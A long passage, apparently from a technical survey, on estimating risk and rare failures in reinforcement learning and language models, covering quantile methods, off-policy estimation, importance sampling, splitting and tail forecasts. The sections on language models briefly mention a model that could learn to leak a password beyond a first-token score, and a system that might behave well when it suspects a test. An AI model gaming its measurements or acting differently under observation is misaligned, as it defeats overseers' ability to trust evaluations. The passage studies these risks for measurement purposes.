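For example, let m be 4, so the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The estimates for s are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the targets are 1, 3, 5 and 10. One target in four lies below the estimate of 2, which is more than 0.125, so that estimate is too high. With a learning rate of 0.4, it falls by 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. The estimates of 4 and 6 also fall by 0.05, and the estimate of 8 rises by 0.05. As in Luo and Delage's update for the VaR, each estimate settles where, on average, a fraction τᵢ of the targets lies below it. To estimate the CVaR at 25%, the agent takes the lowest of the four estimates. With more quantiles, it averages the lowest quarter.

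Each update depends only on the fraction of targets below the estimate, so a target of −2,000 moves the estimate no further than a target of −20 does. This limits the noise, but an estimate that starts far from the true value needs many steps to reach it.

Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, report that Rowland and colleagues proved that this method converges but did not establish how many samples it needs. Cheng, Peng and Zhang answer that question for a different method of computing such quantiles. A simulator supplies n random transitions for each state-action pair, and the program uses them to estimate a model, from which it calculates the quantiles by dynamic programming. With high probability, the largest error in any state's quantiles is at most on the order of √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor,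 where m is the number of quantiles. Keeping the same error bound with ten times as many quantiles therefore requires about ten times as much data.

Their experiment suggests that adding quantiles can require much less extra data than this. In a process with two states, one action and γ = 0.9, they tried 20, 50 and 100 quantiles with between 10 and 10,000 samples per state, repeating each combination 1,000 times. The error was almost exactly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per state, and depended only weakly on the number of quantiles.

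### Confidence intervals

An engineer also needs to know how far an estimate might be from the truth. When episodes are independent, the engineer can resample them and see how much the estimate changes. This simple resampling doesn't work for a machine that runs without interruption, because it produces one long sequence of dependent steps.

In *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, Peng and Zhang (2026) construct intervals from a single sequence. Their agent stores a full distribution for each state. After each step, it mixes the old distribution for s with a little of the distribution for s′, scaled by γ and shifted by r. The final estimate averages the distributions over the whole run.

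The agent also keeps many copies of the estimate, which it updates from the same steps. At each update, it chooses independently for each copy, with equal probability, whether to skip the update or make it with twice the usual learning rate. If the copies end up far apart, the estimate is uncertain. For a 95% interval, the agent subtracts the original estimate from each copy, then subtracts the 97.5% and 2.5% quantiles of these differences from the original estimate. If the original CVaR estimate is −5 and those quantiles are 2 and −3, the interval runs from −7 to −2.

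Peng and Zhang prove that the probability that such an interval contains the true value approaches the intended level as the run gets longer. The result covers the variance, CVaR and expectiles, as well as quantiles under stricter conditions. It doesn't give the length of run needed.

The assumptions exclude several cases from earlier sections. The process must keep returning to every state, which rules out an error state that ends the episode. For CVaR, the quantile at level α must be unique. Fast's return has a unique quantile at 10%, but at 5% every number from −20 to 10 is a quantile, so the result does not apply. Intervals for quantiles require a continuous density, which Fast's return lacks at every level.

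Cheng and colleagues tested intervals based on their own method in the same two-state process. With 10 samples per state, the nominal 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the correct value in only 83% to 86% of runs. They contained it in 93% to 95% of runs with 100 samples per state, and in 95% to 97% with 10,000.

This is encouraging, but it was an easy test for a risk measure. The intervals were for the average of a smooth function of the return, not for a tail average. The "correct value" also came from the approximation with m quantiles rather than from the true distribution. The two can differ a lot when m is small, as they did for Fast with five quantiles, so a narrow interval could still miss the true value. Cheng and colleagues also assume that rewards have a continuous density, which excludes the soda-can robot because its rewards are fixed.

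### Data from another policy

All these methods need data from the policy being evaluated. Collecting that data means running the policy, which may be unacceptably dangerous in fields such as medicine. Off-policy estimation instead uses data collected under other policies, such as hospital records of treatments that doctors chose by other rules.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, do this for problems with a single decision. They first estimate the whole distribution function F(t), the probability that the return is at most t, and then calculate any risk measures they want from it. Their basic tool is importance sampling. Each logged episode receives a weight w, the probability of its action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The estimate is

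F̂(t) = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of all episodes with a return of at most t)

Suppose the old policy chose an action with Fast's returns 20% of the time and an action with Steady's returns 80% of the time, and the new policy always chooses the first. Fast's episodes have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and Steady's have a weight of 0. If 1,000 logged episodes include 200 of Fast's, with 10 crashes, the estimated probability of a crash is 10 × 5/1,000 = 0.05. This is correct, but it is based on 10 crashes, while 1,000 episodes of the new policy would include about 50. Its standard error is about 0.016, compared with 0.007 for an estimate from those episodes.

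If the log happens to contain 210 of Fast's episodes, the weights add up to 1,050, and the estimated probability of a return of at most 10 is 1.05. Huang and colleagues either cap the estimate at 1 or divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n.

The same F̂ gives many risk measures without more data. If F̂ is within ε of the truth everywhere and returns span a range D, the error is at most Dε for the mean, Dε/α for the CVaR and 3D²ε for the variance. These limits all hold at once, because every measure comes from the same curve. The error in VaR has no such limit, because VaR can jump as α changes, as Fast's does at 5%.

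The guarantees are loose. In the example with 1,000 episodes, the formula for the capped estimate bounds the error in F̂ at about 0.51 with 95% confidence, which is useless for judging a 5% tail.

### Correcting the estimate with a model

A model that predicts the distribution of returns for each action can reduce the noise. On its own it is biased wherever its predictions are wrong, so Huang and colleagues combine it with the weights. The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction for the new policy and adds a weighted average of the model's errors on the logged episodes:

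F̂(t) = average of {model's F(t) for the new policy + w × [1 if the return was at most t, otherwise 0, − model's F(t) for the logged action]}

In the example with 210 of Fast's episodes and 10 crashes, suppose the model predicts a crash probability of 0.04. The correction is 5 × (10 − 210 × 0.04)/1,000 = 0.008, so the estimate is 0.048. This is close to 10/210, the crash rate observed in Fast's episodes. The weights now multiply only the model's errors, so they add less noise when the model is better. The name "doubly robust" refers to the case where the old policy is unknown and has to be estimated. With enough data, the risk estimate is then correct if either the model or the estimate of the old policy is correct.

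Huang and colleagues tested the method on two classification datasets, treating each predicted class as an action. The new policy followed a trained classifier, and the old policy guessed at random 90% of the time and otherwise followed the new one. Across 500 runs on the PageBlocks dataset, the doubly robust method needed about a tenth as much data as importance sampling to reach the same error. On OptDigits, the doubly robust method did worse than importance sampling on small samples, when its model was poor, but overtook it as the data increased and the model improved.

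### Why long episodes are difficult

In a task with many steps, the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of all its actions. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state. An episode that differs from the new policy in even one step then has a weight of 0. If the old policy takes the same action as the new one 99% of the time, about 13% of logged 200-step episodes match the new policy, and each has a weight of about 7.5. If the old policy agrees 95% of the time, only about one episode in 28,500 matches, and its weight is about 28,500. An engineer with 1,000 episodes would then probably have none that match.

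This affects estimates of the mean less, because each reward has to be multiplied only by the weights of the actions up to that point. Estimating the distribution function requires the product of all the weights, because whether the total return is below t depends on every reward.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, extend the doubly robust estimate to this setting by correcting the model at every step. For a logged step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the estimate is

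F̂(t from s) = F̄(t from s) + w × [F̂((t − r)/γ from s′) − F̄(t from s, a)]

where F̄ is the model's prediction. The program works backwards from the end of each episode and averages the results over all episodes. The raw estimate can fall as t rises, or leave the range from 0 to 1, so the program replaces it by its running maximum and caps it.

Even a perfect model eliminates only the noise from the old policy's choice of actions. The product of the earlier weights still magnifies the noise from random rewards and transitions. Huang and colleagues prove that when each state can occur at only one step, no unbiased method can have lower variance than theirs has with a perfect model. Better statistical methods therefore can't fully compensate for an old policy that rarely behaves like the new one.

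They tested the method on two tasks with up to 200 steps, using old policies that mixed the new policy with random actions:

| | Cliff walk | Diabetes simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Task | cross a 4 × 12 grid beside a cliff | choose insulin doses |
| Reward or cost | cost of 1 per step, 100 for entering the cliff | +1 for healthy glucose, −1 if too high, −2 if too low |
| New policy | learned by Q-learning | the simulator's built-in controller |
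| Repetitions | 1,000 | 100 |

In both tasks, the doubly robust estimates of the distribution, the mean and the CVaR at 25% had lower errors than the importance sampling estimates. The model alone sometimes did better on very small samples. In the cliff walk, though, it was accurate for low costs but inaccurate for high costs, which are the worst outcomes. This is a serious weakness when assessing risk, and the doubly robust correction largely removed it.

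The tests favoured methods with a model. The cliff walk has only 48 cells, and the program divided the diabetes simulator's continuous state space into a finite number of states. A tail of 25% is also much easier to estimate than one of 1%.

Even without a model, the estimate depends on whether the program adds up the weights from the bad end or the good end. In the example with 210 of Fast's episodes, adding up the weights of the crashes gives a crash probability of 0.05. Adding up the weights of the 200 safe episodes gives 200 × 5/1,000 = 1, which leaves a crash probability of 0. An engineer estimating the bad tail should therefore count from the bad end. In the cliff walk, where the bad outcomes are high costs, counting from the high end was far more accurate for both the CVaR and the mean. For returns, the paper recommends counting from the good end, but its variance formula supports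 counting from the bad end there too.

### The whole distribution for the price of the mean

Some recent work suggests that learning the full return distribution takes no more data than learning its mean. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extends this claim from tables of states to estimates that are linear in features of the state. The agent fixes a grid of possible returns and learns the cumulative probability at each grid point. The number of samples it needs to reach an error of ε grows with 1/ε², as for the mean. Once the grid has at least 1/(1 − γ) points, or 100 at γ = 0.99, adding more points takes more memory but no more samples.

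The claim is correct for the error measure that Jin and colleagues use, the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the average gap between the estimated and true quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. In the sample of 1,000 episodes with 43 crashes, the estimated quantiles of Fast are off by 30 for levels between 4.3% and 5% and correct everywhere else. The distance is therefore 0.007 × 30 = 0.21, the same as the error in the mean, but the CVaR at 5% estimated from the same sample is off by 4.2.

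In general, a distance of ε between the estimated and true return distributions guarantees only that the error in the CVaR is at most ε/α. The agent can estimate the whole distribution with the same amount of data as the mean, but it needs more to estimate the tail accurately, because few of the samples fall there. With the whole distribution, the agent can use one set of data to estimate the CVaR at every level of α and every other measure of the return.

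The guarantee also covers only the distance between the estimate and what the algorithm would learn from unlimited data. Even with unlimited data, the algorithm may not learn the true distribution if the features describe the states poorly. The guarantee also weights each state by how often the policy visits it. If the policy enters a state once in 10,000 steps, a distance of 50 in that state adds at most 0.5 to the overall figure. The states just before a rare crash are often this rare, so the estimates there can be badly wrong while the overall error is small.

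## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

The rarer a failure is, the more episodes it takes to estimate its probability. If a policy fails with probability p, plain simulation with n independent episodes has a relative standard error of

√((1 − p)/(np))

Estimating a failure probability p by counting failures takes roughly 100/p episodes to reach a relative standard error of 10%. That is about 100,000 episodes if p is 1 in 1,000, and about 10¹¹ if p is one in a billion.

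A policy that fails in 0.3% of episodes has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without a failure. An engineer who sees no failures in 1,000 episodes can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure probability p is below about 0.3%. After n episodes without a failure, the limit is about 3/n. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) describes a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the car is worth deploying.

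An engineer who can't afford this can make failures more frequent and correct for it, reach them in stages, or extrapolate from near misses.

### Making failures more frequent

Importance sampling can reweight simulated trials as well as logged data, so an engineer can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur. Suppose 1% of a car's trips are on ice, the car crashes on 10% of those trips, and it never crashes otherwise. Its failure probability is 0.001. If the engineer makes half of the simulated trips icy, each icy trip gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The car now crashes on 5% of simulated trips, and the weighted estimate is still 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 on average. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the failure probability takes about 1,900 simulated trips, compared with about 100,000 if only 1% were icy.

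Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the relative variance of such an estimate into two parts:

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the fraction of simulated episodes that fail, and D measures how unevenly the new distribution favours the different ways of failing. In the example, r is 0.05 and D is 0, so the bracket equals 19.

D can be large without the engineer noticing. Suppose one trip in 1,000 also passes through an unlit tunnel, where the car always crashes, so the true failure probability is 0.002. The engineer doesn't know this and simulates such tunnels only once in 100,000 trips. About 98% of tests with 1,900 trips contain no tunnel and give estimates around 0.001, half the true value. All the crashes in these tests have the same weight, so the estimate looks precise. In the other 2% of tests, a single tunnel crash has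 a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.05. The estimate is right on average, but reducing its standard error to 10% would take 2.5 million trips, 50 times as many as plain simulation.

Uesato and colleagues gave an early demonstration with two kinds of trained agent. One drove a simulated racing car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if it fell. After 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, which left almost no failures to train a predictor on. The researchers therefore used failures by weaker versions of the agent, from earlier in its training, to train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions.

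To find a failure, the program drew many starting conditions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure probability, it drew each starting condition in proportion to its original probability times the square root of its predicted risk, then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If two starts were originally equally likely and one is predicted to be 100 times as dangerous, it is therefore drawn only 10 times as often. This weighting is the best choice if the predictions are correct, because the outcome from any given start is still partly random.

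| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate p, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate p, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The predictor made the search 198 times faster for the car and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid. For estimating the true probability to within a factor of 3 with 95% confidence, the gains were about 14 times for the car and 34 times for the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues determined the true probabilities by brute force, running 5 million episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid.

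The predictor helps less with estimation than with search, because a search needs to find only one failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind. If the final agent fails in ways that its weaker versions did not, the predictor may rate the starting conditions for those failures as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain simulation, and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation, but it doesn't help with failures that plain simulation also misses.

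### Reaching a failure in stages

Splitting expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a robot tilts past 10° in a tenth of episodes, past 20° in a tenth of those, and falls in a tenth of those, its probability of falling is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A typical program works as follows:

1. Run N episodes and give each a severity score.
2. Set a threshold that the worst 10% reach, and keep only those episodes.
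3. Make small random changes to the kept episodes, rejecting any change that takes the score back below the threshold, until there are N episodes again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the episodes are failures. The estimate is this last fraction times 0.1 for every threshold passed.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare how many samples two methods need to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000. Plain simulation needs about 10 million for a 10% error, while splitting needs roughly 100,000, with 20,000 at each of five levels.

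The method depends on a score that rises as a failure approaches. Suppose some falls result from a sudden motor fault while the robot is upright. Step 2 discards the upright episodes, and small changes to the tilted ones may never produce the fault. In that case, the program returns only the probability of a gradual fall, and its output doesn't show that the sudden falls are missing.

A poor score can also make the estimate too high. Wang and colleagues applied splitting with a hand-made score to errors in recognising handwritten digits, and it systematically overcounted them, even after they had tuned its settings. A score learned from labelled examples reduced the estimate's average error by a factor of 400 to 500. But learning a score this way requires examples of failures, which the engineer may not have.

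### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory describes the shapes that the far tail of a distribution can approach. In one common case, the probability of exceeding a severity x falls exponentially with x, so its logarithm follows a straight line. If one episode in 100 exceeds a severity of 6 and one in 1,000 exceeds 8, extending the line gives an estimate of one in 100,000 for exceeding 12. Engineers can make this estimate without observing any failures if they have a score that measures how close each episode came to one.

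Relying on the straight line is risky because other tails pass through the same points. A tail that falls as a power of severity also fits both observations, but it puts one episode in 26,000 above a severity of 12, about four times as many as the straight line. Above 20, its estimate is 650 times higher. A few test episodes near 8 are hardly enough to distinguish the two tails.

### Language models as policies

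A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far, whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and whose episode is a complete response. The model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it may answer the same question harmlessly thousands of times before it gives a harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when it randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request.

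Importance sampling estimates the probability of a harmful response to a single request by drawing responses from a second model, the proposal, which is more likely to produce harmful ones. It then weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, so 500 were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

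Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against brute force, using 10,000 ordinary samples per request. This check is least reliable when the probability of a harmful response is 1 in 10,000, because each set of samples then contains one harmful response on average, and 37% of sets contain none. The comparison excluded requests with no harmful responses in their samples, so the remaining brute-force estimates at this probability would be about 58% too high on average. At 1 in 1,000, the brute-force estimate is more useful, with a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

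Yang and colleagues test importance sampling on much rarer events. They are concerned about agents that run code and manage files, where one unlucky sequence of actions could delete a database. However, they tested events whose probabilities they could verify, mostly the appearance of a given token in a response of 10 to 50 tokens.

Verifying a probability of one in a billion by counting would take about 10¹¹ responses. The reference values were instead calculated from ordinary responses, by adding up the model's probability of producing the chosen token next at each step until the token first appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability that the token appears in a response. Every response therefore contributes to the reference value, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, the standard errors of the reference values were only about 1%.

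Across 319 events and two small models, the method's advantage over brute force grew as events became rarer. For tokens with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token responses, the method needed about 1,100 responses per estimate to be within a factor of 10 of the truth in 95% of repetitions, while brute force needed about 92 million. Including the computation needed to prepare the proposal, brute force still took about 950 times as much computation as the method. For three tokens in a fixed order, the gain was at most 35-fold, and for the most common of these sequences, with a probability of about 1 in 400, the method took 60 times as much computation as brute force.

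These results show that importance sampling can estimate probabilities as small as one in a billion, but not yet that it can do so for an agent's real failures. As with logged episodes, each weight is a product of ratios, one for each step. If the proposal makes each token of some failing response 10% less likely than the original model does, a 50-token response has a weight of about 190, and a 500-token response has one of about 10²³. A sample will almost never contain such a response, and Yang and colleagues warn that nobody can tell from the weights in a sample what the sample is missing.

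### Splitting over prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often random prompts lead to wasteful responses, such as those of 20,000 tokens or more. A list of 200 random numbers determines each prompt, so the program can change a prompt slightly by changing the numbers. The severity score is the length of the response.

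For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the last set of responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response reaching that length was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, based on 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have found about one such response in the same number of attempts. The method needs only the model's responses, whereas both importance sampling methods also need access to its internals.

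Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling in four cases. In each, the average of five splitting runs was within the 95% interval from plain sampling, but they don't claim accuracy for probabilities lower than those in these cases. They also mention an error that their program doesn't correct. If many responses have the same length, 15% of all responses might reach a threshold meant for 10%. The program still multiplies by 0.1, so its estimate is a third too low.

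### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than in testing. They first measure, for each test query, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

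−log Q(n) = C n^(−k)

and fit C and k to the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q by 3/4, so the forecast is about 0.0056 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000.

The total risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is 63%.

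To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and compared each forecast with the highest probability among held-out queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all settings tested, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. To keep the amount of computation manageable, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which they could calculate exactly from the model's token probabilities. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, so applying the method to billions of queries relies on the line staying straight well beyond that range.

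The forecast also fails if the test lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind that produces the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 0.02, although about ten of them would each have a 0.5 probability of producing the behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. They address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the squared error of that forecast. They also add a rule that discourages the model from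 becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in a grid world where only 0.15% of layouts contained traps. A test set of 96 layouts usually included no layouts with traps, while a deployment set of 1,920 included about three. On new layouts, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher return. Adding a simple correction fitted to the training tasks raised the factor to 52 for the training and 26 for ordinary training. In a game where a language model must not reveal a password, the error fell by a factor of about 60.

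A model trained this way could also lower its measured risk without becoming safer. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so the model could learn to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each model and found 388 leaks before training and none after. A more serious limitation is that the training sets already contained the rare kinds of task, so the experiments don't show that the model also becomes predictable on kinds nobody thought to include.

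Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of failure by analysing the network itself, without needing any failing inputs. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active independently with probability 1/100, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰, far too small to find by sampling. Such a model of the network is hard to justify, and in the organisation's experiments the approach had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

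### Inputs that the tests leave out

Each of these estimates holds for a particular distribution of inputs. Suppose a fraction ε of the inputs in real use is of a kind that the test distribution leaves out. The real failure probability could then be as high as

(1 − ε)p + ε

An engineer who cannot vouch for one in every 10,000 inputs cannot guarantee a failure probability as low as one in a million, however precisely they estimate p.

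The choice of inputs can affect an estimate more than statistical error does. When Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. One model's estimated probability of an overlong response fell from 0.545 to 0.0093. Angell and colleagues reworded each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 0.19 with the riskiest wording.

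Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. This is sensible for ordinary users, but attackers change their queries in response to the model. The Alignment Research Center adds that a system might deliberately behave well when it suspects a test, so even a perfect copy of past inputs could give a false estimate.

### How bad a failure can get

Tests can also hide how much damage a failure does. Eshra and colleagues stop each response three tokens past the 20,000-token threshold, so they cannot distinguish a response that would have ended at 21,000 tokens from one that would never have ended.

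If severity has no limit, even the average loss may be impossible to estimate from tests. Suppose the probability of a loss greater than x is 1/x, for x of at least 1. Losses up to 1,000 contribute about 7 to the expected loss, losses up to a million contribute about 14, and the total grows without limit, so the expected loss and the CVaR are both infinite. The average over 1,000 test episodes would still be finite, and an engineer could not tell from it that the expected loss is infinite.

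In a simulator, the designer sets the largest possible loss, for example by giving a fall off a cliff a reward of −100. That makes the risk easier to estimate, but it doesn't limit the damage outside the simulator. Only the system's design can do that, for example by capping how much money a trading agent can commit or how fast a robot can move.

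## Plotting and comparing risk and value over time

A single estimate describes the risk of one policy at one moment. To see how risk and value change together, engineers plot both against the weight that the algorithm gives to value, the number of training steps, or the time within an episode. They can also plot value directly against risk. The meaning of a plot depends on its horizontal axis. A steady rise in risk is normal as the weight on value grows, but a steady rise within episodes, averaged over many of them, means the estimate is wrong.

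### Risk and value against the weight

Geibel and Wysotzki plotted risk and value against ξ, the weight on value that their algorithm raises step by step, for a tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best when the outflow from the tank is 0.8. The inflow is random. On average it starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and recovers to 1.2 by the end of the 16 steps. The tank level y changes by a tenth of the difference between the two flows:

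y(t + 1) = y(t) + 0.1 × (inflow − outflow)

The level starts at 0.4, and any level outside the range 0.25 to 0.75 is an error state. At each step the controller chooses one of 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05, and its reward is minus the squared distance of the outflow from 0.8.

The reward has no penalty for a bad level, so a controller that always chose 0.8 would get the best possible return, 0. But with average inflows the level would reach 0.74 after four steps, and the inflows vary enough to push it past 0.75 at that step in about 30% of episodes. To reduce this risk, the controller has to let out more than 0.8 early, which lowers its return.

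Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of controller, starting with a closed-loop controller that observes the time and the current level. The open-loop controller receives only the time and its own past actions, so its policy is a fixed list of 16 outflows. For both, the estimated risk and the estimated value rose with ξ. The open-loop controller's lowest estimated risk was 0.021, and its risk rose much faster than the closed-loop controller's.

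With exact solutions, neither curve can ever fall. Suppose a policy with value V₁ and risk ρ₁ is best at ξ₁, and one with V₂ and ρ₂ is best at a higher weight ξ₂. Then

ξ₁V₁ − ρ₁ ≥ ξ₁V₂ − ρ₂ and ξ₂V₂ − ρ₂ ≥ ξ₂V₁ − ρ₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (ξ₂ − ξ₁)(V₂ − V₁) ≥ 0, so V₂ is at least V₁. The left inequality then implies that ρ₂ is at least ρ₁. A dip in either curve therefore means that the algorithm failed to find the best policy or evaluated it inaccurately. The feed-tank results fluctuated, and Geibel and Wysotzki found that choosing the policy with the highest estimated value among those within the risk limit worked better than choosing the largest ξ that met the limit.

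They used the same kind of plot to test whether the controller needed more information. Inflows at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.95, so past levels help to predict the next inflow. Giving the closed-loop controller the two previous levels improved the weighted score, ξV − ρ, at many values of ξ. At high values of ξ the difference disappeared, because both versions then chose an outflow of about 0.8 regardless of the level.

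In a harder version, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits. The lowest risk the algorithm reached was 6.2%, so it found no controller that would meet a limit of 5%. The researchers suspected that observing more variables, such as the inflow rates, would lower this minimum.

### The feed-tank comparison

The curves show the learner's own estimates. To compare their controllers with an earlier method, Geibel and Wysotzki trained each controller 10 times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 new episodes. The earlier method, which Li, Wendt and colleagues published in 2002, computes a fixed list of outflows from a known model with Gaussian inflows. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, where lower is better.

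| Method | Level stays in range with probability 80% | Level stays in range with probability 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 method | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Closed-loop learner | 0.00758 | 0.02 |
| Open-loop learner | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The closed-loop learner's deviation is 38% lower than the 2002 method's at 80% and 59% lower at 90%, partly because it observes the level and the 2002 method doesn't. The open-loop learner, which is a fairer comparison, did 15% better than the 2002 method at 80% but 29% worse at 90%. The learning algorithm's advantage is therefore mainly that it can use feedback and needs no model of the inflows, not that it optimises better.

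The measured risks are also somewhat uncertain. With 1,000 test episodes, a measured risk of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.0095, so the true risk could easily be 0.08 or 0.12. This matters because a controller can reduce its deviation by taking more risk. Between the two columns, the open-loop learner's deviation falls by about 0.005 for each extra percentage point of risk. Its lead over the 2002 method at 80% is only 0.0019, so a small excess of risk could explain it. The closed-loop learner's lead at 90% is 0.028, which is far too large to be explained by a small excess of risk.

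Geibel and Wysotzki also tried Neuneier and Mihatsch's method, which weights disappointments and pleasant surprises differently according to a parameter κ. They plotted risk and value for values of κ from −1 to 1, but the method always found the same policy, which keeps the outflow at 0.8. This policy's return is 0 in every episode, so caution about variance or the worst case gives no reason to change it, even though the tank often leaves its permitted range. The policy Silent poses the same problem. A penalty for leaving the range would have allowed κ to affect the policy, so the experiment shows only that the method cannot detect this risk with this reward.

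### Value against risk

The weight ξ is a poor axis for comparing methods, partly because other methods don't have it. For Steady, Fast and Silent, a plot against ξ has only two jumps, at 0.1 and 0.3. If the engineer doubles all the returns, the jumps move to 0.05 and 0.15, although the policies are the same.

Policies can be compared on a plot with risk on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis. One policy dominates another if its risk is no higher and its value is no lower, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. The frontier consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Steady (risk 0, value 8), Fast (risk 0.05, value 8.5) and Silent (risk 0.2, value 9) are all on the frontier. A policy with a risk of 0.1 and a value of 8.4 is not, because Fast has a lower risk and a higher value.

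A weighted score can miss part of the frontier. A policy with a risk of 0.1 and a value of 8.6 is not dominated by any of the three, but it lies below the straight line from Fast to Silent, so no ξ makes it the best. An engineer who can't randomise between Fast and Silent would want to know about this policy. To find it, the engineer needs a search that limits the risk directly.

The axes can also show the mean return and a measure of the lower tail of returns. In *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Théate and Ernst (2022) compared the standard DQN algorithm with one that chooses actions by an equally weighted sum of the mean return and the VaR at 10%. They tested both algorithms in three small grid worlds, each with a safer and a riskier route.

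| Task | DQN: mean, VaR | Cautious program: mean, VaR | DQN scores higher if the weight on the mean exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 0.3, −1.246 | 0.1, −0.126 | 0.85 |
| Random wind | 0.703, 0.118 | 0.625, 0.346 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.347, −1.03 | 0.333, 0.018 | 0.99 |

Neither program dominates the other in any of the tasks. The cautious program has the higher weighted sum in all three, as expected, because it maximises that sum and DQN does not. Comparing the VaR and mean return separately is more useful. In the third task, caution improves the VaR by more than 1 and lowers the mean return by only 0.014, a trade-off nearly anyone would accept. The choice is less clear in the first task, because caution lowers the mean return by two thirds.

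### Risk within an episode

A robot or a plant controller can update its estimated risk after every step. Under a fixed policy, the true failure probability ρ then has no expected drift. In an ordinary state, the recursion for ρ reduces to

E[ρ(s′)] = ρ(s)

so the average risk after the next step equals the risk now. Good news lowers it in some episodes and bad news raises it in others, but the two cancel.

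Suppose a machine runs for three steps and fails with probability 0.1 at each.

| Steps completed | Fraction already failed | Risk for machines still running | Average over all machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0 | 0.271 |

The average stays level only if it includes the episodes that have ended, counting each as a risk of 1 if it ended in failure and 0 if it ended harmlessly. If the engineer leaves them out, the plotted risk falls from 0.271 to 0 even though the policy is no safer.

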